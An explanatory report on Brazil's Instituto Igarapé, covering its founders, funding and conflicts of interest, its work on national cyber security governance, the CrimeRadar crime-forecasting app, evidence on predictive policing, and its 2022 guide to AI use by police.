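# Instituto Igarapé and its work on digital security and AI governance

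## What the Igarapé Institute is and how it works

The Igarapé Institute (Instituto Igarapé) is a non-profit research and policy organisation in Rio de Janeiro. Ilona Szabó de Carvalho and Robert Muggah founded it in 2011 to work on public security, which in Brazil means above all homicide, policing, guns, drugs and prisons. The institute took an early interest in cyber security and later began working on AI governance, which covers the laws, technical standards, public bodies and voluntary promises through which governments, companies and others steer how people build and use artificial intelligence. Examples include a binding statute on automated decisions and a company's pledge to test a system before selling it.

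### The founders

Szabó, a Brazilian political scientist, worked in investment banking for about five years before joining Viva Rio, a non-governmental organisation. There she coordinated a large disarmament campaign in the mid-2000s and worked on the 2005 referendum, in which voters rejected a ban on selling guns to civilians. She then coordinated the Latin American Commission on Drugs and Democracy, and from 2011 to 2016 she was executive secretary of the Global Commission on Drug Policy, a group of former presidents and other public figures who argue for drug reform. The new institute ran that commission's international secretariat in the same years, according to Instituto Igarapé's *Segurança Pública*, so from the start it had access to heads of state that few young research groups have.

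Muggah is a Canadian political scientist with an Oxford doctorate. From 2000 to 2011 he directed research at the Small Arms Survey, a Geneva project that studies guns and armed violence, according to Small Wars Journal's *Robert Muggah*. In 2007 he co-founded the SecDev Group, a consultancy on digital risk, with Rafal Rohozinski and Deirdre Collings. The name stands for "security and development", and SecDev says the three first planned the company as a "think-do tank" that would bring academics and practitioners together.

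Four years later the institute took up much the same idea in Brazil. According to its *Caderno das Demonstrações Contábeis 2024* (2025), it was founded to make public policy and social action more effective by connecting policy researchers with the people who carry policy out, and to treat security and development as one agenda.

The founders, a married couple, still lead the institute. Szabó is president, and Muggah is now head of innovation, though some reference works still list him as research director. Melina Risso, who previously directed the Sou da Paz Institute, a Brazilian anti-violence group, is director of research. Laura Trajber Waisbich, the deputy programme director, signed the latest annual letter with them. The board of directors has five members, including Szabó. The Igarapé Institute's *Who we are* also lists a three-member supervisory board and an honorary council of two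 former presidents, Fernando Henrique Cardoso of Brazil and César Gaviria of Colombia.

### Research and tools

The institute calls itself a think-and-do tank. It publishes research, builds tools and works directly with governments. The Igarapé Institute's *About Igarapé* describes the "do" part as direct support for designing and running pilot projects that others can then scale up. Pilots have the advantage of testing an idea with the people who would have to use it, but the organisation promoting a tool may also be the one judging whether it worked.

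Two early tools, neither of which relied on AI, show the range of the institute's work. One is an interactive map of the trade in small arms, light weapons and ammunition, a version of which was online by 2012. By Instituto Igarapé's count, it draws on more than 35,000 records of exports and imports from 1992 to 2014, covering some 262 states and territories. Each record links an exporting country to an importing one, so users can pick a country and year and follow the flows in or out without searching through trade tables. Because smuggled guns leave no customs record, the map shows only declared trade, and a country with heavy trafficking but few legal imports can appear to have little trade in arms. The map is still useful as public information, and it required nothing from governments beyond existing data.

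The body-camera project was much more demanding. Instead of buying dedicated cameras, the institute developed an application that made an officer's mobile phone record video, sound and GPS position. Supervisors could check where a patrol had been and what had happened there, and both officers and members of the public would have a record to use in a dispute. The institute tried the system with police in Rio de Janeiro and in South Africa. It says it wanted to increase transparency and strengthen oversight of police work, but where it states this aim, it reports no measured effect on the use of force, complaints or arrests. The application illustrates how the institute likes to work, but it is weak evidence of any change in policing. Any effect would also depend heavily on whether officers are allowed to switch the recording off, who watches it, and what happens when it shows misconduct.

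A phone that films every encounter also collects personal data on people the police do not suspect of anything. Brazil's 2018 general data protection law (LGPD in Portuguese) requires anyone who handles personal data to have a legal ground, such as consent or a legal duty. They must also collect only what a specific purpose requires and keep the data secure. People can ask to see and correct the data an organisation holds on them. The law gives stricter protection to data on health and religious belief, and to biometric data such as a stored template of a face.

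Article 4 of the law, however, exempts processing done solely for public security, national defence, state security or the investigation and prosecution of crimes. The article still requires a separate statute to govern such processing, which must be proportionate and strictly necessary, and bars private companies from handling the data unless a public body supervises them. Without that statute, a police force is exempt from most of the detailed duties that apply to a hospital or a shop. This gap is relevant to nearly everything the institute has written about police technology.

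Working directly with governments also carries political risk. In early 2019 Sergio Moro, then justice minister, named Szabó to an unpaid seat on the National Council for Criminal and Penitentiary Policy, which advises on prisons and criminal policy. Supporters of President Jair Bolsonaro attacked the choice on social media, and Moro withdrew the appointment on the president's order. The institute's published research can still have influence after such setbacks. When the Supreme Federal Court decriminalised possession of marijuana for personal use in 2024, several judges cited a technical note the institute had published in 2015, according to the Igarapé Institute's *Financial Statements* (2025).

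### Money, staff and independence

The institute is mid-sized for a policy research organization. Its operating income was about R$15.3 million in 2024 (roughly US$2.5 million at the rate used in its dollar accounts) and about R$17.0 million in 2025. Funders tie roughly two thirds of that to agreed projects. The figures below come from its latest annual report, *Relatório Anual Igarapé 2025* (2026).

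| Millions of reais | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Project income, tied to agreed work | 10.1 | 11.0 |
| Donations for general use | 4.5 | 4.6 |
| Services sold | 0.1 | 1.2 |
| Surplus for the year | 4.9 | 1.9 |

The jump in services sold is the most interesting change, because an organisation that sells services has clients as well as donors. The surplus fell because the institute booked R$3.15 million in donations as an expense in 2025 and spent about R$1.1 million on consulting services, up from R$0.2 million.

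Instituto Igarapé broke down most of its 2024 income by type of donor. General donors, who include individuals and legal entities, gave R$5.5 million, foundations and institutes R$4.7 million, governments R$3.9 million, and companies, listed separately, less than R$0.6 million. No single type dominates, but the largest category is the least transparent because it mixes people and organisations without naming them. The English edition of the accounts reprints the 2023 donor table, so the Portuguese edition is the one to use. Norway stood out among the named project funders, with R$2.1 million still to be spent at the end of 2024.

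The supporters named for 2025 include the British foreign ministry, the Dutch embassy, Norway's climate and forest fund, the Inter-American Development Bank, the Gordon and Betty Moore Foundation, Porticus, Founders Pledge and the paper company Klabin. Most of these fit the institute's environmental work. No large technology company is among them, which is a change from earlier years. Google's think tank, Google Ideas, was an early partner, and in 2014 Eric Schmidt, then Google's executive chairman, chose the institute for one of his ten New Digital Age grants. At the end of 2023, the accounts still showed R$138,020 of unspent project money under Uber's name, for a platform on violence against women.

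Technology companies matter here because of Muggah's other work. He remains a principal of SecDev, where he leads work on digital harms and digitally secure cities, according to the Robert Bosch Academy's *Robert Muggah*. The firm sells advice on digital, cyber and geopolitical risk to governments, companies and international organisations. SecDev says its past work includes open-source intelligence tools for the US Special Operations Command, a partnership with the data-analysis company Palantir, and advice to Facebook and TikTok on limiting the harm that violent extremists do on their platforms. Muggah has also advised ByteDance, Google and Meta, according to the World Economic Forum's *Robert Muggah*, and Small Wars Journal also lists Uber.

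So a co-founder of an institute that recommends rules for digital technology has also taken work from companies those rules would apply to, and from security agencies that buy such technology. This is a standing conflict of interest that readers of the institute's papers on platforms, surveillance or AI should know about, although none of this shows that a client ever influenced a finding. The institute is open about the connection and gives SecDev a prominent place in his biography, next to a consulting role at McKinsey.

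The institute's safeguards are mostly financial. According to the Igarapé Institute's *Governance*, it commissions internal and external audits every year and publishes its bylaws, the minutes that amend them, an accountability report and the names of partners and funders. The bylaws forbid it to distribute its income or assets. Its outside auditor, Audisa, gave the 2024 accounts an unqualified opinion. These measures are real controls on money, but an audit doesn't test whether a policy paper suits one of its author's clients. An organisation needs a rule on disclosing outside interests and stepping aside to deal with that risk, and the published list of governance documents includes no separate policy of that kind.

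The annual report lists 41 staff, from the two founders to research assistants. Many work on the Amazon, environmental crime or finance for nature, and none has AI or digital security in their job title. The institute has data analysts and developers. Its team page has also listed a data scientist, not named in the report, who earlier wrote technical notes on AI regulation at Brazil's Senate.

### Where digital work sits in 2026

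The Igarapé Institute has changed the place of digital issues in its structure several times. An early self-description listed cyber security as one of five subjects, alongside drug policy, citizen security, peacebuilding and safer cities. The institute later organised its work around public, climate and digital security, and an older version of *About Igarapé* still describes it that way. The accounts for 2024 briefly describe a separate Digital Security Program with two main activities: a task force on predictive analysis, run with the US think tank New America, and a map of more than 550 AI regulations, the forerunner of the AI-GED database.

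That programme no longer exists as a separate unit. In 2025 the institute redefined its priorities around three pillars, Security, Nature and Climate, with international cooperation running through all of them. AI became one of three lines of work under Security, next to organised crime and to peace and security, and the Igarapé Institute's *Security* shows the same arrangement. The change of label matters too. "Digital security" had room for hacking, disinformation and data protection. The new line, "AI security and ethics", is narrower, and its stated aim is to promote safe and aligned AI with partners in the Global South, with a focus on human rights and democratic resilience. ("Aligned" here refers to AI systems that behave as people intend.)

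In the institute's AI work, "Global South" means the countries that UN Trade and Development classifies as developing. These are broadly Africa, Latin America and the Caribbean, most of Asia, and the Pacific islands. The classification follows region more than income or power, so it includes China as well as Singapore, which is richer than most of Europe. Any count of what the Global South has done on AI depends heavily on those two countries.

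AI is a small part of the institute's current output. None of the eight main results that Instituto Igarapé claims for 2025 concerns AI. They cover environmental crime, deforestation, gold tracing, forest finance and the reach of its publications. Brazil hosted the UN climate summit that year, and the institute took part in 50 events and meetings there. Its list of priorities for 2026 begins with environmental crime and ends with AI safety and democratic resilience in the Global South.

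## Cyber security and digital governance in Brazil

Cyber security, the protection of computers, networks and the people who use them, was the institute's first digital subject. Cyber defence is the military part of it. Gustavo Diniz and Muggah surveyed cyber security across Latin America in *A Fine Balance* (2012). With Misha Glenny, who writes on organised crime, they then argued in *Deconstructing Cyber Security in Brazil* (2014) that the country had given its army the leading role although most of the harm came from people stealing money.

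### The case against a military lead, and the case for one

The army opened its Center for Cyber Defence (CDCiber) in 2010. Diniz and colleagues saw it as a product of "securitisation", the international relations term for presenting a problem as a threat to the nation. A government that does this can justify emergency laws, soldiers and secrecy that the public would otherwise resist.

Their evidence on crime came mostly from banks, security companies and CERT.br, the national team that collects reports of computer incidents. Those reports rose from about 6,000 in 2000 to more than 466,000 in 2012. Reporting was voluntary and internet access grew roughly tenfold over about the same period, so the increase overstates how much the risk to each user grew. The banking federation put its members' fraud losses at US$750 million in 2011, but US$450 million of that came from telephone and card scams.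 A security vendor's estimate of US$8 billion a year for all internet crime in Brazil is much harder to check.

Government figures better supported the view that Brazil faced far more online theft than attacks by foreign armies. Raphael Mandarino, then head of federal information security, said that 320 federal networks received about 2,000 attacks an hour and that 70 per cent of these sought banking information from public financial institutions. Such counts can include failed automated probes, and Diniz and colleagues knew of only two attacks that had made government data public.

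Spending, however, favoured military cyber defence over the policing of cybercrime. CDCiber received US$60 million in 2012, with another US$200 million due by 2015, and had nearly a hundred trained officers. The Federal Police's cybercrime unit in Brasília had about 20. The comparison is imperfect because the police also had small teams in most states and nobody knew what all of Brazil's forces spent on cybercrime. One press report found that the government had spent only 8.9 per cent of the 2012 cyber defence budget, mostly on buildings. The figures are therefore better evidence of the government's priorities than of what the military or the police could do.

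The army had real arguments for a role in cyber security. In 2013 Edward Snowden, a former US intelligence contractor, revealed that the US National Security Agency had spied on President Dilma Rousseff and the state oil company Petrobras, a kind of threat that police could not stop by making arrests. The Stuxnet worm, which targeted an Iranian uranium plant, had shown that code could damage machinery. Brazil was also about to host the World Cup and the Olympics, and its law already gave the armed forces a role in protecting events attended by foreign leaders. At the start of an attack, it is often impossible to tell whether a criminal or a state is responsible. Diniz and colleagues themselves called the military's cyber budget minuscule compared with the threats.

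These points justify a military role, but they don't show that the military should lead. Brazil had fought no war on its own soil since 1870. Military control also didn't guarantee secrecy. Researchers found in 2020 that the army, the navy and the foreign ministry had for decades used cipher equipment from Crypto AG, a firm tied to the CIA, as Hurel noted in *Cybersecurity in Brazil* (2021). Civil liberties also suffered when CDCiber and the civilian intelligence agency, ABIN, monitored social media during the mass protests of 2013.

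Diniz and colleagues wanted better investigators and forensic laboratories in the federal and state police, closer cooperation between state forces, and perhaps the recruitment of skilled hackers. These measures matter in cases like one from October 2016, when hackers changed the Domain Name System registrations of all 36 of a Brazilian bank's web addresses, according to the Igarapé Institute's *Brazil struggles with effective cyber-crime response*. The system matches web addresses to servers, so whoever controls a registration can send customers who type the correct address to a fake copy of the site. Catching such a gang requires quick access to registration records and cooperation between police forces, neither of which depends on a military command.

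### Who held which powers

Louise Marie Hurel and Luisa Cruz Lobato shifted the institute's focus from budgets to how cybersecurity is organised. For *A Strategy for Cybersecurity Governance in Brazil* (2018), they brought together technical specialists, officials, academics, companies and civil society groups. They also mapped the bodies responsible for cybersecurity and found that power lay mainly with six of them.

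| Body | Main role in 2018 |
|---|---|
| Institutional Security Office (GSI) | Advised the president and set information security rules for the federal administration |
| CTIR Gov, inside the GSI | Coordinated the response to incidents on federal networks |
| CERT.br, linked to the national internet steering committee | Received incident reports from across the country and trained response teams |
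| Cyber Defence Command | Ran cyber defence for the three armed forces from within the army |
| Federal Police | Investigated attacks on federal bodies and cross-border cybercrime |
| ABIN | Gathered intelligence and developed secure communications for government |

The main problem was coordination between these bodies. The GSI's department wrote rules that other agencies tended to implement only in part, and no central agency had both the authority and the budget to enforce them fully. Officials treated much of cyber security as a national security matter, which kept universities and civil society out of policy-making. Yet the same organisations had worked together well during the major events of 2012 to 2016, when CERT.br, the military centre and a special Olympic response team shared information. Hurel and Lobato concluded that cooperation was possible but depended on temporary events.

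They also objected to the habit of responding to security problems by blocking services and creating new criminal offences. Brazil's internet bill of rights, the Marco Civil, had protected free expression, privacy and equal treatment of traffic since 2014. In 2015 and 2016, judges nevertheless ordered blocks on messaging applications because investigators could not access encrypted data. Such orders put pressure on a company by cutting off millions of users.

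Hurel and Lobato proposed a national cyber security strategy and an agency to run it. Their model was Brazil's internet steering committee, in which government shares seats with business, academics and civil society.

In February 2020, the government adopted its first National Cybersecurity Strategy, known as E-Ciber, covering 2020 to 2023. It set out ten strategic actions, including creating a national council and giving the GSI a central coordinating role. Critics called the strategy a letter of good intentions. Hurel welcomed its support for encryption and international standards, but noted that it had no budget or measures of progress and mentioned only "society", not "civil society". She also doubted that the GSI, a fairly small office staffed largely by the military, could coordinate cybersecurity for the whole country.

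In November 2020, ransomware, software that locks files until the victim pays, hit the Superior Court of Justice, Brazil's second-highest court. According to Hurel, the attack exposed poor system maintenance and the lack of any routine for passing on warnings. Many federal agencies had no named contact for incidents and no shared protocol, and no specific rules covered information sharing between government and companies. Banks were ahead because a 2018 Central Bank resolution required them to develop ways of sharing incident information.

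Her six recommendations included a yearly public report on progress, permanent channels with civil society and academics, and a review of whether the GSI could handle its new duties. She also asked for rules on coordinated vulnerability disclosure, in which someone who finds a flaw reports it privately so the owner can fix it before others learn of it. She was wary of a general cyber security law because she feared Congress would confuse cyber security with disinformation.

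### What Brazil did next

In 2023, President Lula's government created a National Cybersecurity Policy and a committee to oversee it. The committee drafted Brazil's second national cybersecurity strategy, which a decree brought into force in 2025. The account below draws on the *National Cybersecurity Strategy (E-Ciber)* (2025) from Brazil's Institutional Security Office, and on *Cyber Threats in Latin America*, an independent 2026 article, for the stalled agency.

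| Proposal from the institute's researchers | What Brazil did |
|---|---|
| Stronger police work on cybercrime (2014) | Ratified the Budapest Convention on Cybercrime; promised joint action against digital crime |
| A national strategy (2018) | Adopted one in 2020 and another in 2025 |
| An agency to run it (2018) | Planned one, but the reform stalled |
| A voice for civil society and academics (2018, 2021) | Gave nine of the committee's 25 seats to members from outside government |
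| Better sharing of information on incidents and flaws (2021) | Made information exchange a goal and left detail to later plans |
| A yearly public report (2021) | Set a five-year target for national cyber security maturity |

The match is closer on paper than in practice. Groups that defend users' rights share the nine outside seats with companies and universities, and the government's 16 members can outvote all nine. The 2025 decree binds only the federal executive, so a court like the one attacked in 2020 can choose whether to follow it.

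Progress has been slow. Brazil scored 40 per cent compliance in 2020 and 44 per cent in 2023 in reviews using Oxford University's maturity model. Half of the items improved slightly and 21 per cent got worse. Brazil's Institutional Security Office (GSI) now aims to reach at least the "Established" level, the model's midpoint, in every area within five years. The planned agency would regulate, carry out inspections and manage major crises, but according to *Cyber Threats in Latin America* it faced budget problems and a presidency that had other priorities and may also have been reluctant to create a body outside its control. The military's role is also unsettled. The GSI published the new strategy, and the armed forces' remit still extends to critical national infrastructure.

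The institute's work has standing among specialists, but this does not show how much it influenced government policy. The Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung, a German political foundation, published the 2014 study in Portuguese, and EU Cyber Direct, a European cyber diplomacy project, summarised the argument of Diniz and colleagues. Muggah and Glenny wrote about the subject in *Brazil's Cybersecurity Conundrum*, on the blog of the US Council on Foreign Relations. *Cyber Threats in Latin America* cites several of Hurel's later writings.

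There is more evidence that the policy agrees with the institute's proposals than that the institute influenced it. The government received 166 contributions on the draft 2020 strategy during a consultation of about three weeks, but it never made clear how it used them, so outsiders cannot trace a clause to a contributor. The main ideas also predate the institute's proposals. A government green paper called for national coordination and stakeholder participation in 2010, and Hurel and Lobato themselves cited a 2015 federal strategy on the lack of a central agency. The institute's researchers stated these ideas more clearly and kept advocating them. No citation or committee seat on record links the 2023 policy or the 2025 strategy to their papers.

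### City services and disinformation

National strategies leave much of the cyber risk with cities, which run hospitals, traffic lights and water systems on small technology budgets. *Designing Digital Safety into the Smart City*, an article listed on the Igarapé Institute's *Digital Security* page, discusses the cyber threats that cities and their residents face and how cities can become safer, alone or in networks.

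An attack on a water utility that controls its pumps remotely could begin when an employee opens a false invoice containing a program that steals a password. The intruders could then use the password to enter the office network, find a link to the control room and lock its computers. Engineers would no longer be able to see the pressure in the pipes or switch pumps from their desks, so they would have to send crews to work the valves by hand while parts of the city lost water. The intruders might also have copied customers' names, addresses and bills.

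Safety by design means building in protections before an attack. A utility can separate its office network from its pump controls, require a second proof of identity besides the password, keep backups offline and practise running the system by hand. Hurel and Lobato similarly advised cities to update systems regularly and protect the networks and devices that daily life depends on. A network of cities can also provide early warning, which is useful because attackers may send the same false invoice to a dozen utilities in a week and few towns can afford their own response team.

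In 2016 attackers temporarily disabled the websites of several Brazilian public utilities and of Rio's military police. Website outages like these are a nuisance, but an attack that shuts down a utility's pumps can cause a health emergency and requires different defences.

Hurel and Lobato made recommendations on disinformation but did not measure how false stories spread. They recommended public education, more openness from platforms about how they rank and remove content, and respect for free speech in any countermeasure. They also said that researchers who monitor social networks should remove names, prefer public data, and study how a story spreads without building files on the people who share it. Those limits are sensible in a country whose army had recently watched protesters online. Lula's government later gave countering online disinformation and extremism a higher priority than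 cyber security, according to the Carnegie Endowment's *Brazil's Cyber Strategy Under Lula*.

### Criminal networks, digital money and AI

Diniz and colleagues listed gangs' use of digital tools as an emerging threat in 2014, but by 2026 the institute treated it as routine. *From Narco Cartels to Criminal Networks*, a report the Igarapé Institute (2026) published in June, describes groups that use encrypted messaging, drones, satellite internet and cryptocurrency, and that recruit on Instagram and TikTok. After police broke into encrypted phone services such as EncroChat and Sky ECC, criminals moved to systems that they host themselves or that have no central server.

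The Igarapé Institute proposes an updated form of the 2014 argument, that Brazil should trace criminal money and strengthen civilian investigators. It contrasts two operations from 2025. In October, a police assault on Rio favelas held by the gang Comando Vermelho killed many people, and by early 2026 the gang was rebuilding at the edges of the area. In São Paulo, a financial investigation into the rival Primeiro Comando da Capital led to raids in August, the freezing of about R$2 billion, and charges against dozens of people, including lawyers and financial staff. The report recommends permanent teams of prosecutors, tax officials, central bankers and police who can trace cryptocurrency and map criminal money in financial technology firms.

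The contrast is persuasive, but it is not a controlled test. The two operations hit different gangs in different cities, and a few months is too little time to know whether the São Paulo network will also recover.

The report covers AI much more briefly. It states that Brazilian criminal organisations use synthetic voices and deepfake video, which imitates a real person's face, for financial fraud. It cites only one source for this, the cryptocurrency analysis firm Chainalysis (2024), and gives no figure for the losses. It is more specific about the police, who lack the means to detect AI-generated fraud and trace cryptocurrency. It adds that laws in many countries are several years behind criminal practice.

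*Cyber Threats in Latin America*, an independent article, supports the emphasis on profit, describing criminals after money as arguably the region's most serious cyber threat. Brazil and Argentina are known for producing malicious banking software. The article describes an "agentic" turn, in which attackers use AI systems that can carry out a series of steps with little supervision. Unlike cloned voices on the telephone, which deceive people, these systems also threaten the networks themselves.

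The case for military preparation has also grown stronger. US forces reportedly used cyber capabilities in the January 2026 operation that seized Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, and Brazil's president reportedly asked how well prepared Brazil's defences would be. Crime remains the more common problem, but it is poorly measured. Practitioners consulted for the article said that victims in Latin America seem more likely than others to pay ransoms and hide the payments from the authorities, which leaves no reliable baseline for judging how much damage AI adds.

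## Artificial intelligence in policing

In August 2016, during the Rio Olympics, the institute launched CrimeRadar, a free application that forecast crime across Greater Rio. Crime prediction software uses past records to estimate where and when crimes are likely or, more controversially, who is likely to commit them. CrimeRadar forecast only places and times. Police forces usually keep such forecasts to themselves, but the institute offered them to residents and tourists. In *What happens when we can predict crimes before they happen?*, Muggah (2017) called CrimeRadar the world's first crime forecasting platform for the public.

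### From police records to a map

The institute gathered and checked the data. According to *Crime prediction for more agile policing in cities* (Aguirre, Badran and Muggah, 2019), the data analytics firm Via Science wrote the algorithms, and Mosaico, a local software firm, designed the interface. The crime records came from the civil police through the state's Institute for Public Security. A press report quoted in Legally Sociable's *The first publicly available “pre-crime” map* (2016) put the total at about 14 million events from 42 police precincts between January 2010 and March 2016. The team also used data from the police emergency line.

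According to *Policiamento Preditivo*, a set of University of São Paulo lecture slides by Simões-Gomes, the developers kept 252 of the 1,097 types of offence in the records for the model, covering violent crimes, robberies and crimes without a victim.

The mathematics came from the study of earthquakes. An earthquake makes aftershocks nearby more likely for a while, and some crimes cluster in a similar way. Statisticians call a model of this type a self-exciting point process. In its general form, the expected rate of crime at place s and time t is:

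λ(s, t) = μ(s) + Σ g(s − sᵢ, t − tᵢ)

The term μ(s) is the background rate, or how much crime the place usually has. The sum runs over all earlier crimes, and g is the extra risk each one adds, which fades with distance and time. A corner beside a busy nightclub might have a high background rate all year, and a robbery there would raise the forecast further for a few days.

CrimeRadar converted the result into a relative risk score from 0 to 9 for the following week and coloured the map from green (low risk) to red (high risk). Users could also view crimes recorded over the previous 12 months. Muggah reported that about 80 per cent of lethal violence occurred in less than 2 per cent of the city's street blocks. Such concentration is the main reason to expect any location-based crime forecast to work.

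The developers wanted to avoid exposing victims or stigmatising particular streets, so they removed personal details and showed risk in what Muggah called "250 square meter blocks". He probably meant squares with sides of 250 metres, which would blur locations as he intended. A block of 250 square metres would be only about 16 metres across.

He gave no accuracy figure. His evidence of success was a survey of "dozens of users", which showed that the application had helped them decide how to move around the city. A proper test would have measured how well the forecasts matched later crimes, and whether they did better than a simple map of the previous year's crimes. Outsiders could not easily run that test. Muggah described the platform as open-source, but Aguirre and colleagues wrote that Via Science had used its own proprietary software.

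By July 2019 the public version's website was still online, but nobody was updating the data or the algorithm, and a notice warned visitors that the predictions were out of date. In their case study three months later, Aguirre and colleagues nevertheless credited CrimeRadar with better safety, more economic activity, more efficient police patrols and even lower carbon dioxide emissions. They gave no figures for these benefits and acknowledged that evidence on crime prediction worldwide was mixed. The claim about patrols is especially weak because the institute had built the Rio application for the public.

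From 2018 the institute developed a second version with the military police of Santa Catarina, a state in southern Brazil. It planned a randomised controlled trial for 2020 to measure crime, displacement of crime to other areas, response times and public trust. This was the right test, but the institute reports no result from it on its page about the police version. It does state there that mapping and prediction systems can help police cut homicides by up to 10 per cent and recorded crime by up to 40 per cent.

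### How missing reports and patrols distort a forecast

Unreported crimes leave no record, so a model will treat the places where they happen as safer than they are. CrimeRadar's developers met this problem in their first maps, which showed most favelas in light green and richer neighbourhoods as full of crime, according to a 2019 version of an article by Daniel Edler Duarte that Simões-Gomes quotes. People who distrust the police or fear the gang that controls their street have good reasons not to report a crime, while a driver in a wealthy district may need a police report to claim on insurance.

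This casts doubt on Muggah's finding, which he thought surprising, that several middle- and upper-income neighbourhoods had comparatively high risks of crime. The risks may have been real, but a difference in reporting could produce the same pattern. The developers also removed data they considered unreliable, including data from areas with chronically poor public services. This was statistically defensible, but it left the application with the least information about some of the people who most needed protection.

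Patrols can cause the opposite error. In a hypothetical case, two neighbourhoods have the same amount of drug dealing, but past records show ten offences in one and eight in the other. The software sends the only patrol to the first neighbourhood, where officers find five more offences. The record is now fifteen to eight, so the software sends the patrol back, and the gap keeps growing. Ensign and colleagues (2017) called this a runaway feedback loop. They found that reports from residents weaken the loop but cannot eliminate it.

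American data show how hard such effects are to trace. The Markup found 7.4 million predictions made by PredPol, a widely used commercial system, in an unprotected online folder. It concluded in *Crime Prediction Software Promised to Be Free of Biases* (2021) that the software perpetuated bias. But only one of the 38 police agencies in the analysis supplied more than a few days of data on when officers had been in the predicted zones, and those data were sparse. Without such records, nobody can tell how far a prediction led to an arrest.

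### What "Future Crime" concluded

The institute set out its own doubts in *Future Crime* (Aguirre, Badran and Muggah, 2019), which it published while building the Santa Catarina version. The paper covers the theory, the market and the main objections, and lists 13 uses of prediction software with any available evidence for each. The cases below show how much the results depend on who did the testing and how.

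| Place and system | Type of evidence | Reported result |
|---|---|---|
| Shreveport, US (PILOT) | Randomised trial | No evidence of a larger fall in crime than in comparison districts |
| Los Angeles, US (PredPol) | Randomised trial by PredPol's founders | Average fall of 7.4 per cent in crime volume |
| Chicago, US (list of people at risk of involvement in a shooting) | Quasi-experiment | No impact |
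| Milan, Italy (KeyCrime) | Quasi-random evaluation | Robberies down 18 per cent |
| Kent, UK (PredPol) | Operational review | Crime down 4 per cent in the pilot |
| La Plata, Argentina | No evaluation | Crime down 40 per cent in hot spots |

A hot spot is a small area where a large share of a city's recorded crime occurs. La Plata is the only place in the full list with a 40 per cent reduction, which is also the upper limit on the institute's CrimeRadar page, and it had no evaluation. The independent or randomised tests found smaller effects or none.

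Aguirre and colleagues concluded that the evidence on predictive policing was mixed for accuracy, response times and crime reduction. They considered hot-spot policing separately. It sends officers to places with a record of frequent crime, and earlier evaluations had found it effective. A police force can do this with an ordinary map, so prediction software is useful only to the extent that it improves on that method. In Kent the gain was small, with 8.5 per cent of crimes falling inside the software's boxes, compared with 5 per cent for boxes drawn by police analysts.

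They suggested that smaller forces might do better to hire analysts and use free mapping software than to buy an expensive package. They advised police to check their data for gaps before buying anything, and to record whether a resident reported each incident or an officer found it on patrol, which would make a feedback loop easier to detect. They also noted that prediction works poorly for domestic violence, because such incidents seldom cluster in particular places. The licence they planned for the police version of CrimeRadar would require forces to meet standards on redress, explanation, accuracy, fairness and auditing.

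In *The Making of Crime Predictions*, Duarte (2021) described how CrimeRadar's developers collected and sorted crime records and converted them into risk scores. He argued that every step produces a new way of seeing crime and so changes how people act on it. On this view, cleaner data would still not give a neutral picture, because someone has to decide which offences count and which areas to leave out. The activist group Nós por Nós also objected, writing on Facebook in August 2016 that the institute's application would widen criminalisation.

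Luísa Cruz Lobato, who had co-written the institute's 2018 paper on cyber security governance, made a related criticism with Victória Santos in *Lógicas de prevenção, legibilidade e intervenção*. They argued that maps of crime risk turn crime into something to manage and push causes such as inequality into the background. They also argued that success is hard to measure, because if police patrol a predicted location and no crime follows, the force can credit the software even if none would have occurred anyway.

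A randomised trial would address that last objection, but not the wider one about causes. Writing later as Daniel Edler, Duarte took a fairly practical view in *Segurança pública na era do Big Data* (Edler, 2025). He accepted that data systems can help police, but found no consensus that prediction reduces crime. Many analysts expect only an incremental gain for forces that already map crime. He and the institute's researchers agree on much of the evidence, and differ mainly on whether better rules and data can make the technology worth using.

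### Cameras and facial recognition

The institute's 2020 study *Mais Câmeras, Mais Segurança?* ("More Cameras, More Security?") examines video surveillance in Salvador, Campinas and Rio de Janeiro. Case studies of three cities can show how authorities buy and run cameras and how the arrangements differ, but not whether cameras reduce crime. That would require comparable areas without cameras or another way to rule out other causes of a change in crime.

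São Paulo's experience shows that how a system is run matters as much as how it is designed. In 2014 the state announced Detecta, which connected cameras to police databases and was meant to send automatic alerts about suspicious behaviour. It cost about R$28 million. According to Edler, state auditors found that police seldom used it, and false alerts overwhelmed the operators. During a demonstration for journalists, the system identified the shadow of a post as a car parked on an expressway.

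Facial recognition allows this kind of surveillance to identify people. The software finds a face in an image, converts its features into a list of numbers called a template, and compares that template with those of stored faces, such as those of people with outstanding arrest warrants. It reports a match when the similarity passes a threshold set by the operator. A higher threshold produces fewer false matches but misses more wanted people, and no threshold eliminates both kinds of error.

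### The 2022 guide

In May 2022 the institute published a guide to the responsible, transparent and secure use of AI in public security. Instituto Igarapé's *Contribuição ao novo marco regulatório da Inteligência Artificial* (2022) contains the guide and the email that sent it to the Senate. The researchers reviewed 48 documents, including national strategies, bills and sets of recommendations, and drew six principles from them. They used these principles to organize 29 questions for police to answer when they plan to buy and use an AI system.

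| Principle | Examples of what police should ask |
|---|---|
| Transparency | What data does the system use, and has anyone independent audited it? |
| Responsibility | How accurate is it, and who answers to a person it harms? |
| Legality | What is the legal basis, and does this use need a judge's permission? |
| Security | Are there clear rules for transferring data? |
| Privacy | How does the system comply with data protection law? |
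| Equity | Which groups could it harm, and what will reduce that harm? |

Instituto Igarapé's firmest demands concern control over these systems. A human must supervise each decision and be able to reject the system's recommendations, since an officer who can only confirm a match adds no protection. Police and suppliers should suspend the system if they cannot satisfactorily reduce the harm to vulnerable groups. The institute also rejects the idea that police may use a technology merely because it is available.

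Other parts are less strict. Many duties apply only "when possible", there is no minimum accuracy, and the police force answers the questions about its own purchase. But the institute also wants police to anonymise personal data used for public security. Taken literally, this would stop a force from using facial recognition to find anyone, because the technology's purpose is to identify people.

A system with a low false-match rate can still produce mostly false alarms when few of the people scanned are wanted. Suppose police scan 100,000 different people at a festival, 20 of whom are wanted. The supplier advertises a false-match rate of 0.1 per cent, meaning that one innocent person in a thousand triggers an alarm, and can honestly call the product 99.9 per cent accurate. The system will produce about 100 false alarms among the 99,980 people who are not wanted. Even if it also finds all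 20 wanted people, police could stop about five innocent people for each wanted person.

A buyer who asked only about accuracy would learn the 0.1 per cent figure and might be reassured by it. Asking about risks and measures of social impact would reveal the problem if someone converted the rate into an expected number of people stopped. That calculation depends on how many wanted people police expect in the crowd, which the institute does not explicitly ask.

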